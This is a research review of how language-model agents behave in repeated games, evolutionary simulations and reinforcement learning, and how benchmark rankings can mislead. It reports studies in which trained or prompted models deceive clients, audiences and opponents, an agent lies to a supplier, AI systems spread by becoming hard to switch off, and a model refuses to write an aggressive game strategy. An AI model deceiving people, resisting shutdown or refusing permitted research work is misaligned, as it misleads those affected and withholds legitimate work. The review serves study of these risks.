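In 100 runs from the even start, aggression took over 14 percent of the time, far below the neutral benchmark of 33 percent. From the two-thirds start, it took over in 66 percent of runs, close to the benchmark of 67 percent. If cooperative and neutral players count as one type, the formula predicts 21 and 61 percent. The observed rates differ from these predictions by 7 and 5 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance in 100 runs.

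#### What self-critique and noise changed

Willis and colleagues also tried two other prompts. In one, the model criticized its own strategy and then rewrote it. In the other, the model first devised a strategy for a realistic situation, such as a negotiation over trade rules, without any mention of game theory. They ran each version again with noise, giving every move a 10 percent chance of changing to its opposite. The table shows how often the runs ended in an aggressive equilibrium, with only aggressive players left.

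| Model and prompt | Even start | Even start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, self-critique | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, realistic situation | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-critique | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, realistic situation | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

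Self-critique and noise often raised the rate, but both lowered it for GPT-4o's basic strategies when most players started out aggressive. The payoffs explain the effect of self-critique. It raised the aggressive strategies' average score from 2.05 to 2.47, which reduced their disadvantage in a mixed population. But it also meant that cooperative strategies earned more against aggressive ones (2.53) than aggressive strategies earned against each other (2.20). Aggression was therefore no longer evolutionarily stable, and cooperative strategies could spread even when most players were aggressive.

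The aggressive strategies improved largely by cooperating more. A population of them earned 2.20 points a round after self-critique, up from 1.81. So players can score quite differently in two aggressive equilibria, and a higher takeover rate doesn't always mean more defection.

Noise cut what Claude's cooperative strategies earned against each other from 2.99 points to 2.07, while its aggressive strategies earned about the same against cooperators. This narrowed the gap between them, so chance decided more of the runs. In 11 of the 12 noisy tests, aggression still took over in a smaller percentage of runs than its starting share. In the other test, it took over in 37 percent of runs against a starting share of 33 percent, a difference within the range of chance. In these tests, noise mostly weakened selection against aggression without creating selection for it.

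Some of the differences between the models came from how they understood the task. Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. Claude also frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a situation about academic scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering. When a model refuses, there is no aggressive strategy to be judged weak, and the results from the remaining situations don't reflect the refusal.

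### Newer models

Two later studies by Zúñiga Bolívar used the same method, with 500 runs per condition. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Not a Monolith* (August 2026) tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of aggressive takeover across models and prompts.

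| | Even start | Even start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral benchmark | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–19% | 15–37% | 35–66% | 41–63% |
| Four Western models, 2026 | 2–27% | 14–40% | 12–65% | 52–77% |
| Four Chinese models, 2026 | 1–23% | 25–44% | 17–70% | 55–80% |

Without noise, aggression took over from an even start less often than chance would predict, in every model and with every prompt. This is the most consistent result in the three studies, but it does not hold with noise. Among the Chinese models, aggression took over more often than its starting share would predict in seven of the 12 tests from an even start and six of the 12 from an aggressive majority. Several of these rates, such as 44 and 80 percent, are too high to attribute to chance, so selection sometimes favored aggression. The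 models wrote separate strategies for the noisy games, so the noise was not unexpected.

Noise sharply increased how often aggression won with Qwen3-Max. Under the basic prompt, the model's aggressive strategies never cooperated. Without noise, they earned 1.00 point a round against everyone, while its cooperative strategies earned 3.00 against each other and lost almost nothing to aggressors. These are nearly the payoffs of always defect and a population of reciprocators, for which the takeover formula predicts that aggression wins 1 percent of runs from an even start and 20 percent from a two-thirds start. The actual rates were 1 and 19 percent. With noise, they rose to 44 and 77 percent, the highest of the four Chinese models under that prompt, possibly because Qwen's reciprocators punished accidental defections so harshly that they lost most of the benefit of meeting one another, as grim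 trigger does.

Zúñiga Bolívar groups Qwen and Kimi as resistant to takeover by aggression and DeepSeek and GLM as prone to it. That fits the noiseless tests under the basic prompt, where aggression took over in 1 to 2 percent of runs for Qwen and Kimi and 8 to 9 percent for DeepSeek and GLM. But it doesn't fit Qwen's results with noise. A benchmark that ran only one version of the test could make Qwen look like either the safest or the riskiest of the four, depending on whether that version included noise.

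The studies also differ in how they turned descriptions into programs. In the May study, each company's own model wrote the code, so a company's strategies could do badly because of bad programming. The August study used GPT-5.4 Mini for all four Chinese models, which makes them easier to compare. (The August paper describes the original experiment as letting each provider's model write its own code, but Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout.) As a check, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 rewrite a random 10 percent of the programs. The rate of aggressive takeover under the basic prompt changed by at most 4 percentage points, but rewriting all the programs could have a larger effect.

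In five of the 12 noiseless tests from an even start, the rewriting changed which peaceful attitude won most often. That matters little here, because cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically in most of them.

### Groups too large for retaliation

All these experiments used two-player matches, in which a reciprocator can punish the player who defected, which it usually can't do in a larger group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games. The prompts asked for either "collective" strategies, which put the group first, or "selfish" ones. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who they were.

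In the public goods game, for example, each player starts with 1 point and can keep it or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back half of its own point in a group of four, but only about 3 percent of it in a group of 64.

One of the other games required at least half the group to contribute to avert a disaster, and the other involved harvesting a shared resource. The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs, and followed them for 2,000 generations. The table shows the final results. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible) to 100 percent (the highest).

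| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. Small groups kept many more collective players in two of the games. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups happened to consist entirely of collective players and did so well that others copied them. A group of 64 is very unlikely to consist entirely of collective players by chance.

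Retaliation is also less targeted in a large group, because a player who stops contributing to punish one defector reduces the payoffs of 62 other players as well. But contributing also returns less to the contributor in a larger group, so the experiment can't show how much of the collapse comes from the loss of retaliation. The results also varied with the strength of selection, although large groups still had the greater risk of a bad outcome.

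### Programs that can read each other

Players who could see in advance how an opponent would respond might not have to learn it by being exploited. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before play begins. A program can therefore limit its cooperation to opponents whose code shows that they will cooperate too.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this in December 2025 with agents running on Kimi K2. Each agent had one of three objectives:

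- **Payoff maximization:** get the highest score, with no other constraints.
- **Cooperative payoff maximization:** get a high score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent.
- **Deceptive payoff maximization:** get a high score, using deception where it helps, including misleading code.

Two agents wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, saw the results and each other's code, and rewrote their programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that color, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

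The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, starting with equal shares of the three types. They also mapped where other starting mixes would lead. The prisoner's dilemma had two stable end states, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix.

Neither result shows that aggression wins. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they did not score much more than the agents they played. The payoff maximizers had no instruction to exploit anyone, and their programs mixed exploitation with defense. They may also have won the Coin Game partly through skill, because planning a route on a grid is harder than writing a version of tit for tat, and they had no second goal to satisfy. All the agents ran on one model, and another model might produce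 a different map. The payoffs also come from only ten runs.

The agents also read their opponents' code less than the setup allowed. Their programs analyzed it most in the first of the ten attempts and much less afterward, when the agents mainly responded to opponents' past behavior. The cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come more from ordinary reciprocity than from the open code.

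### Does competition select for selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition is likely to make the most influential AI systems selfish. The first of the argument's two premises is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three because companies build new models from old ones and imitate their most successful competitors.

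The second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, which Hendrycks defines as behavior that helps an agent spread, often at the expense of others. Selfish behavior doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. If companies adopt whatever earns the most, agents like the second will become more common.

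The experiments on copying can test only the second premise, because selection is built into their design. Their results seem to contradict it. Without noise, aggressive strategies from ten language models did worse than chance when strategies started in equal numbers, and in Axelrod's simulation the exploitative strategy HARRINGTON died out while tit for tat spread.

This disagreement is partly about words. Tit for tat spreads by cooperating with players who cooperate in return, and it makes no lasting sacrifice for anyone, so its success doesn't show that selection favors altruism. Hendrycks accepts that AI systems might well cooperate with one another for this reason, but is concerned about how they would treat people. Reciprocity is worthwhile only while the other side has something to offer, and Hendrycks expects that much more capable AI systems would eventually have little to gain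 from cooperating with humans, just as people have little to gain from cooperating with ravens.

The main difference is whether the victim can retaliate. A player that can't is like an unconditional cooperator, which a defector can exploit for the whole match. No experiment in which all the players are AI agents with equal power can show what happens to people who can't retaliate. The groups of 64 come closer, because their members could not single out a defector, and selfish strategies won in those groups.

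Hendrycks's example also assumes that an agent's extra options don't change how others treat it, but in a repeated game they often do. Others may refuse to make agreements with an agent that will break them when doing so benefits it. In an open-source game, opponents could see this in the agent's code before playing. The assumption is more plausible for brief encounters between strangers, or when cheating is hard to detect.

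In the Moran process, the score from the game determines which agents are copied. In a market, people decide, and they can drop an agent that cheats them, which is a form of retaliation even if they could never outplay it. Hendrycks gives an example of users choosing in this way: Chrome spread and Internet Explorer declined because users preferred a faster, more reliable browser. But Hendrycks notes that an AI system can also spread by merely appearing useful or by becoming hard to switch off. And the person who chooses an agent isn't always the one it harms. When a model running a vending machine lies to a supplier, the machine's owner gains, so the owner has no financial reason to replace the model unless the supplier finds out.

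The results on reciprocity are good evidence against the claim that copying winners always selects for aggression. They are much weaker evidence about how AI systems would treat people. On that question, Hendrycks relies on analogies with animals, companies and ideas and offers no experiment. A more direct test would include some players who can't retaliate and let human users who see only part of an agent's behavior choose which agents to copy.

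## What training on the score does to behavior

In the experiments on copying, each strategy stayed the same while its share of the population changed. Developers can also use a score to shape how a model behaves. The simplest way is to pick the top-ranked of several finished models. They can also search over prompts or strategies and keep whatever scores best, without changing the model itself. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that choices that earned more reward become more likely.

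A prompt that helps a model win at poker affects only the tasks in which someone uses it, but a change to the model's weights can affect its behavior in any task.

Researchers, including some at Google, have published experiments with searching and training on multi-agent games. Most of the agents they trained were small, and the experiments don't show whether any company chooses or trains its commercial models based on game scores.

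### Choosing and searching by score

Researchers often choose models by rank. For its experiment on competitive bidding, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the top three models in each of two categories from a general leaderboard. But such a rank reveals little about disposition. Affonso found that 25 models behaved much alike in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed unpredictably between versions, and scores on capability tests did not predict it. A developer who picks the strongest competitor therefore gets a level of cooperation that they have not measured or chosen.

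Scoring rules shape behavior more strongly when a search finds the strategies than when people write them, because a search can try many options that nobody would have written by hand. In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes programs that play a game, then revises each one until it wins more than 60 percent of its matches against a pool of earlier programs. The program then joins the pool.

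*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also have a language model rewrite programs, this time for mixed-motive games that unfold over many moves. But in these two papers, all the players run the same program, so a program can't raise the average score by exploiting the other players, which are copies of itself.

### Strategies trained for points

The best-documented search of this kind, reported in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), trained strategies against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod-Python library and used no language models. Most of the strategies came from an evolutionary search that began with 40 candidates, kept the ten best in each generation, made altered and combined versions of them, and repeated this for 500 generations. Others came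 from a particle-swarm search, in which a group of candidates moves through the possible settings, each drawn toward the best that it and the others have found. Despite the paper's title, these methods differ from the reinforcement learning now used on language models.

The most successful strategy is a lookup table that determines the next move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two. Each of these six moves can be cooperation or defection, so the table has 2⁶ = 64 entries.

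Harper and colleagues then held a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches and total-points scoring. They repeated it 50,000 times because 53 of the strategies make random choices. The top 11 strategies had all been trained, and tit for tat never came first. The lookup table led with an average of 2.96 points a round, though it outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. The always-defect strategy outscored about 162. None of the 15 strategies with the most points was among the 15 with the most match wins.

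This mostly tested the strategies against opponents they had already trained on. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* later tested them in thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen entrants. A trained strategy called Evolved HMM 5 had the best typical rank in standard tournaments, which would be first or second in a field of 100. But the entrants came from the same library, so the result doesn't show how the strategies would do against new kinds of opponents.

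#### How the trained winners treat others

One of the simpler trained strategies, PSO Gambler Mem1, remembers only the previous round, which makes its disposition easy to read.

| Previous round | Chance that it cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| It cooperated, opponent defected | 52% |
| It defected, opponent cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

The trained strategy never breaks off mutual cooperation, so an opponent that always cooperates gets 3 points a round. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates for good, tit for tat retaliates once and returns to cooperation. The trained strategy has a 48 percent chance of retaliating, and if it does, it keeps defecting until the end of the match, earning 5 points a round while the opponent gets none. The opponent provoked the first retaliation, but the later defections exploit a player that has gone back to cooperating.

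Harper and colleagues describe the top strategies in similar terms, as cooperating with one another, never defecting first, and exploiting weaker strategies that try defecting. Against weaker opponents, however, part of the evidence that they never defect first is that they always cooperated in the opening round, which doesn't rule out an unprovoked defection later. In an example tournament from *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, the leading lookup table cooperated after only 84 percent of the rounds in which both players had cooperated.

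Training for points therefore produced strategies that cooperate with opponents able to retaliate and take more from some that cannot. Harper and colleagues suggest that this result was partly due to the opponents, several of which retaliate harshly. Their software could also train strategies to maximize the gap between their own points and the opponent's. The researchers did not use this option, but expected it might produce something closer to extortion.

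#### Training for takeover

Harper and colleagues also trained three strategies to take over a population in the Moran process, the model of copying in small groups. At least two of them, TF1 and TF2, learned to use a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets copies recognize one another. The Southampton team had designed such a sequence by hand, but here an automatic search produced one. A 2018 follow-up by Knight, Harper and others attributed this self-recognition to training for takeover.

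A simplified example shows why recognition helps. Five newcomers and five tit-for-tat players all play one another in ten-round matches, and no one loses points by performing the handshake.

| Newcomers' strategy | Total for each newcomer | Total for each tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 110 | 165 |
| Defect against everyone except their own copies | 190 | 165 |

Both kinds of newcomer get 14 points from each tit-for-tat player, but ordinary defectors get only 10 from one another, while newcomers that recognize their copies get 30. Recognition removes the main disadvantage of aggression in a population, which is that aggressors hurt one another as they become common. It doesn't help a lone newcomer, which has no copies to cooperate with. For the same reason, a handshake has little chance to help in a tournament with one copy of each strategy, and neither TF1 nor TF2 was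 among the top 15 on points.

### Reinforcement learning on a model's own points

In reinforcement learning, the reward the designer chooses works much like a scoring rule. The table shows how much a player's reward changes when it cooperates instead of defecting in one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

| What the algorithm rewards | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −2 | −1 |
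| Own points minus the partner's | −5 | −5 |
| Both players' points added together | +1 | +3 |

In a repeated game, retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile for a player rewarded for its own points, but not for one rewarded for its lead over its opponent, because a player that always defects never falls behind.

But retaliation helps only if the partner already retaliates reliably. Standard reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is also learning. Two learners can therefore drift into defection before either has learned to punish it. Small neural networks had shown this pattern since the 1990s, but language models might have behaved differently because they absorb human norms in training.

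In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from the Canadian research institute Mila, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play against themselves in three two-player games, rewarding each side for its own points. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its moves labeled A and B. In that game, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell to it during training. They became greedy in the other two games as well.

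The most elaborate game, Trust-and-Split, works as follows:

1. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1.
2. Each player sends one message, which can be true or false.
3. Both propose how many coins to take. If they ask for more than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

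If there are ten coins and both players ask for all of them, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. Which player values them more changes from round to round, so both earn more over time if each lets the other take the coins when the other values them more.

The models rewarded with their own points told the truth about their hands but then asked for every coin.

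### Training that produced cooperation

Piche and colleagues tried two changes. The first was to reward each agent with the sum of both players' points. The second, Advantage Alignment, keeps each player's own points as the reward but changes how the algorithm learns from them. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average in comparable games. Leaving out some discounting, the method reinforces an action in proportion to

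own advantage + β × (sum of own recent advantages) × partner's advantage

where β sets the strength of the second part. Suppose β is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 1 point of advantage but gives its partner 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If they add up to −2, the result is −4, and it becomes less likely to. In effect, the agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to retaliate when they haven't.

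The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on one small Qwen model.

| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed points | Summed points | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed points | Own points | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
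| Advantage Alignment | Own points | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed points | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on summed points produced agents that cooperated almost perfectly but were easy for a greedy agent to exploit. Advantage Alignment produced agents that reciprocated. They lost little to greedy agents, though they took some advantage of the agents that cooperated unconditionally.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against fixed opponents, rewarding each new agent only for its own points. One learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and gave up coins. Another, trained the same way against an agent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment, learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most points. The reward was the same in both cases,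 so whether the new agent learned to exploit or cooperate depended on how its opponent responded.

Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable, since two of eight training runs still ended in greedy behavior. If those two averaged 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 combines two quite different outcomes. The method also failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, which began producing malformed text in all three runs, although the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for that model. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which a company training its agent against a competitor's might not have.

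#### A shared reward can hide idleness

Giving a group a shared reward doesn't guarantee that its members will cooperate. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained teams of small language models with a common reward in three games. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, reward rose because one agent learned to do the whole job while its partner stood idle. In another layout, where the agents had to pass ingredients to finish, they cooperated. In a harvesting game, reward barely changed even though the agents had learned to leave more of the resource to regrow. A developer who looked only at reward would have overestimated cooperation in the first Overcooked layout and missed it in the harvesting game.

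#### Changing the partners

Agents rewarded only for their own points can also learn to cooperate if they train with the right mix of partners. In a Google study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

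| Training conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and random strategies, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Learning agents and random strategies, identity revealed | Defection |
| Another learning agent only | Defection |

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps and tested each one separately. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to work out how its opponent plays and to adjust during the match. This makes it vulnerable to extortion, as Press and Dyson had argued. But when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and training reinforces the cooperation.

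Varied partners did not have this effect in every experiment. Piche and colleagues also had agents play earlier versions of themselves, but without the extra term from Advantage Alignment, every run still produced greedy agents. Earlier versions of one agent may be too similar to force it to adapt, but the two studies also used very different models. The Google agents had learned only the prisoner's dilemma, so it is still unclear whether the same mix of partners would work for a language model. Their result does show that training an agent on its own score need not lead to defection. Unfamiliar partners can help prevent such a weakness during training, as well as reveal it during testing.

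### Self-play on zero-sum games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses competitive games to teach reasoning. A language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, earning 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the model always plays against its current self, its opponent improves as it does. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which involve games. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 expert games.

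| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains were large for the three base models, which had not been through the later stages of training, and small for the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to reasoning habits such as working through a problem case by case. This habit appeared in 72 percent of the late games they classified and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions.

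These results concern skill, and the study did not measure whether the models became less cooperative. Because *SPIRAL* scores even negotiation as a win or a loss, the models had no incentive to look for deals that benefit both sides. Training also raised the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6 to 84.0 percent in Truth and Deception, a game it had not practiced. This is evidence of better strategy in a game about deception, but not of a greater tendency to deceive elsewhere.

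Later work keeps the zero-sum format. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on *SPIRAL*, and *GameSmith* (2026) expands this kind of self-play with computer-generated games. If laboratories adopt the method because it improves reasoning, their models could play many games that never reward cooperation, even if nobody intends to train a disposition.

### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Some competitions reward a model for winning over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of the audience chose. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's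 comments.

The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is against the untrained version of the same model, so 50 percent would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other messages.

| Audience | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
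|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Customers | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Voters | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Voters | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media users | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media users | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The gain in persuasiveness also carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

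The effect is smaller and less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3 percent gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent. The percentages are also relative to low starting rates. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13. Its false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 while its win rate rose.

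Competition may not have caused every increase, either. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in win rate, so the audience probably wasn't rewarding the false claims. Training a model on its own text might make it invent more details no matter which version it learns from. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would show how much of the increase comes from competition.

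### Learned aggression or an instruction to win

A model can also behave aggressively because it was prompted to. In the open-source games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran, all the agents used the same model, but feints came only from those told to use deception where it helped. A ranking of such agents would partly reflect how well they followed instructions, and changing the prompt could remove the behavior.

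The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Two agents competed for a client's contract, each with private information about its own abilities. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents claimed. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, but its weights stayed the same.

When the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent. The share of their turns that contained deception also rose, from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5. But before any rewriting, every model already made a false claim in at least 84 percent of sessions, and each model's only goal was to win the contract. The experiment therefore shows agents deceiving more as they got better at carrying out an instruction to win, rather than honest agents becoming dishonest.

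The abstract also calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing that would require checking whether a few honest agents could spread among deceptive ones, which a single rewrite can't show. The comparison with honesty is also unclear, because agents told to favor honest strategies still made deceptive claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under those instructions, but by the paper's count it and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 under neutral instructions.

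The reinforcement learning experiments are better evidence that behavior was learned. Piche and colleagues' agents played the same game under two rewards, and they became greedy when rewarded for their own points but not when rewarded for the combined points. In *Moloch's Bargain*, deception usually increased despite an instruction to be truthful. To fully separate the effects of training and prompting, researchers would test a model before and after training, both with a prompt that tells it to win and with one that leaves its aims open. If training made the model more aggressive only under the first prompt, it might just have become better at following that instruction.

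### Whether the behavior carries over

A greedy disposition matters most if it extends beyond the game where an agent learned it. Existing tests only partly show whether it does. *SPIRAL* shows that reasoning skills can carry over from games to mathematics. El and Zou used new products, candidates and articles, but within the same three tasks. Ying and colleagues took strategies developed in one bidding scenario and tried them in nine others, all of which were still contests for a contract. Agents told to favor deception did very well. Gemini and Qwen won every time, while Qwen's honesty-guided version won 67 percent of the time, a difference of about three wins across the nine scenarios.

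There is indirect evidence that narrow training can have wider effects. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated settings. But those examples were chosen because they were unsafe. Training a model to defect in an abstract game with moves labeled A and B may not have the same effect, since the model could learn defection as the right way to play that game.

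Researchers could test this directly with the agents that Piche and colleagues trained, because those agents share a starting model and differ in how they learned. Researchers could give the greedy and cooperative versions the same ordinary work, such as settling a customer's refund or sharing limited computing time with another agent, with no score in the prompt. If the greedy version treated people or other agents worse, the game's reward would have changed its disposition as well as its play.

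## Checking a benchmark's ranking before relying on it

A reader who has a leaderboard and its match logs can check how much the ranking depends on the designer's choices. The check has six steps, most of which need only the logs: comparing the prompt with the table, rescoring the matches, removing opponents, varying the length and noise, estimating the effect of chance, and measuring disposition separately from rank.

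### Compare the prompt with the table

If the prompt tells players to maximize their points but the table ranks them by wins, a model near the bottom may have followed its instructions perfectly. A prompt that pushes models toward one disposition is also a reason to doubt the ranking. Pal and colleagues started with a neutral prompt, which called the moves L and R and said that the final reward was the total number of points, and then added one sentence at a time.

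| Added sentence | What the five models did |
|---|---|
| None | All kept cooperating after mutual cooperation |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Four always defected, and Llama 3.3 played grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost always |
| "Be a saint" | Four always cooperated |

Three models switched from cooperating to defecting when they were told to maximize points, although the instruction changed no payoffs and added almost no information to the prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave a similar instruction in their tournaments. A ranking made with such an instruction may be a poor guide to how the same models play without it, even though the instruction looks like a neutral way to state the goal.

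### Rescore the matches and remove opponents

The next step is to rank the players by total points and, separately, by match wins. In a mixed-motive game, it is a warning sign if the leader on one measure is near the bottom on the other, or if the two orders are unrelated, as they were in Axelrod's first tournament. Outsiders can't make this comparison if the benchmark publishes only wins and losses. If the logs show players giving up points to hurt rivals, a rerun with a split pool would show whether the benchmark's ranking encouraged this.

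Removing opponents also takes only arithmetic. In the version of the four-program tournament that included always cooperate and left out matches between copies, always defect came first with 78 points. The table shows the result of deleting each program and all its matches, one program at a time.

| Program removed | Tit for tat | Grim trigger | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
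| None | 69 | 69 | 60 | 78 |
| Tit for tat | – | 39 | 30 | 64 |
| Grim trigger | 39 | – | 30 | 64 |
| Always cooperate | 39 | 39 | – | 28 |
| Always defect | 60 | 60 | 60 | – |

Always defect keeps its lead when either reciprocator is removed but falls to last when always cooperate is removed, so its win depends on one weak opponent. This should worry anyone who expects to use the model among stronger partners. It also helps to remove whole families of models at once, because if only one of five similar models is removed, the other four can still have the same effect on the ranking. If the benchmark reports ratings, they need to be refitted after each removal.

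Some leads remain after this kind of check. When Pal and colleagues left out matches between copies, Claude's strategy won 11 of their 15 tournaments instead of 12.

### Vary the length and the noise

Testing the effect of match length properly requires new matches, because a language model may play differently if its prompt describes a shorter game. A reader can run a rough test from the logs by recomputing the totals after, say, five and ten rounds, and then without the last round. A top-ranked model that loses its place when the last round is left out has shown that it can recognize when a match is about to end, which is a much narrower ability than readers would infer from the table.

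To check how noise affects the ranking, the reader can rerun the matches with 1 percent of moves reversed, then 5 percent. If the winner changes at 1 percent, that is a bad sign, because agents in real use misread one another at least occasionally.

### Estimate how often chance changes the winner

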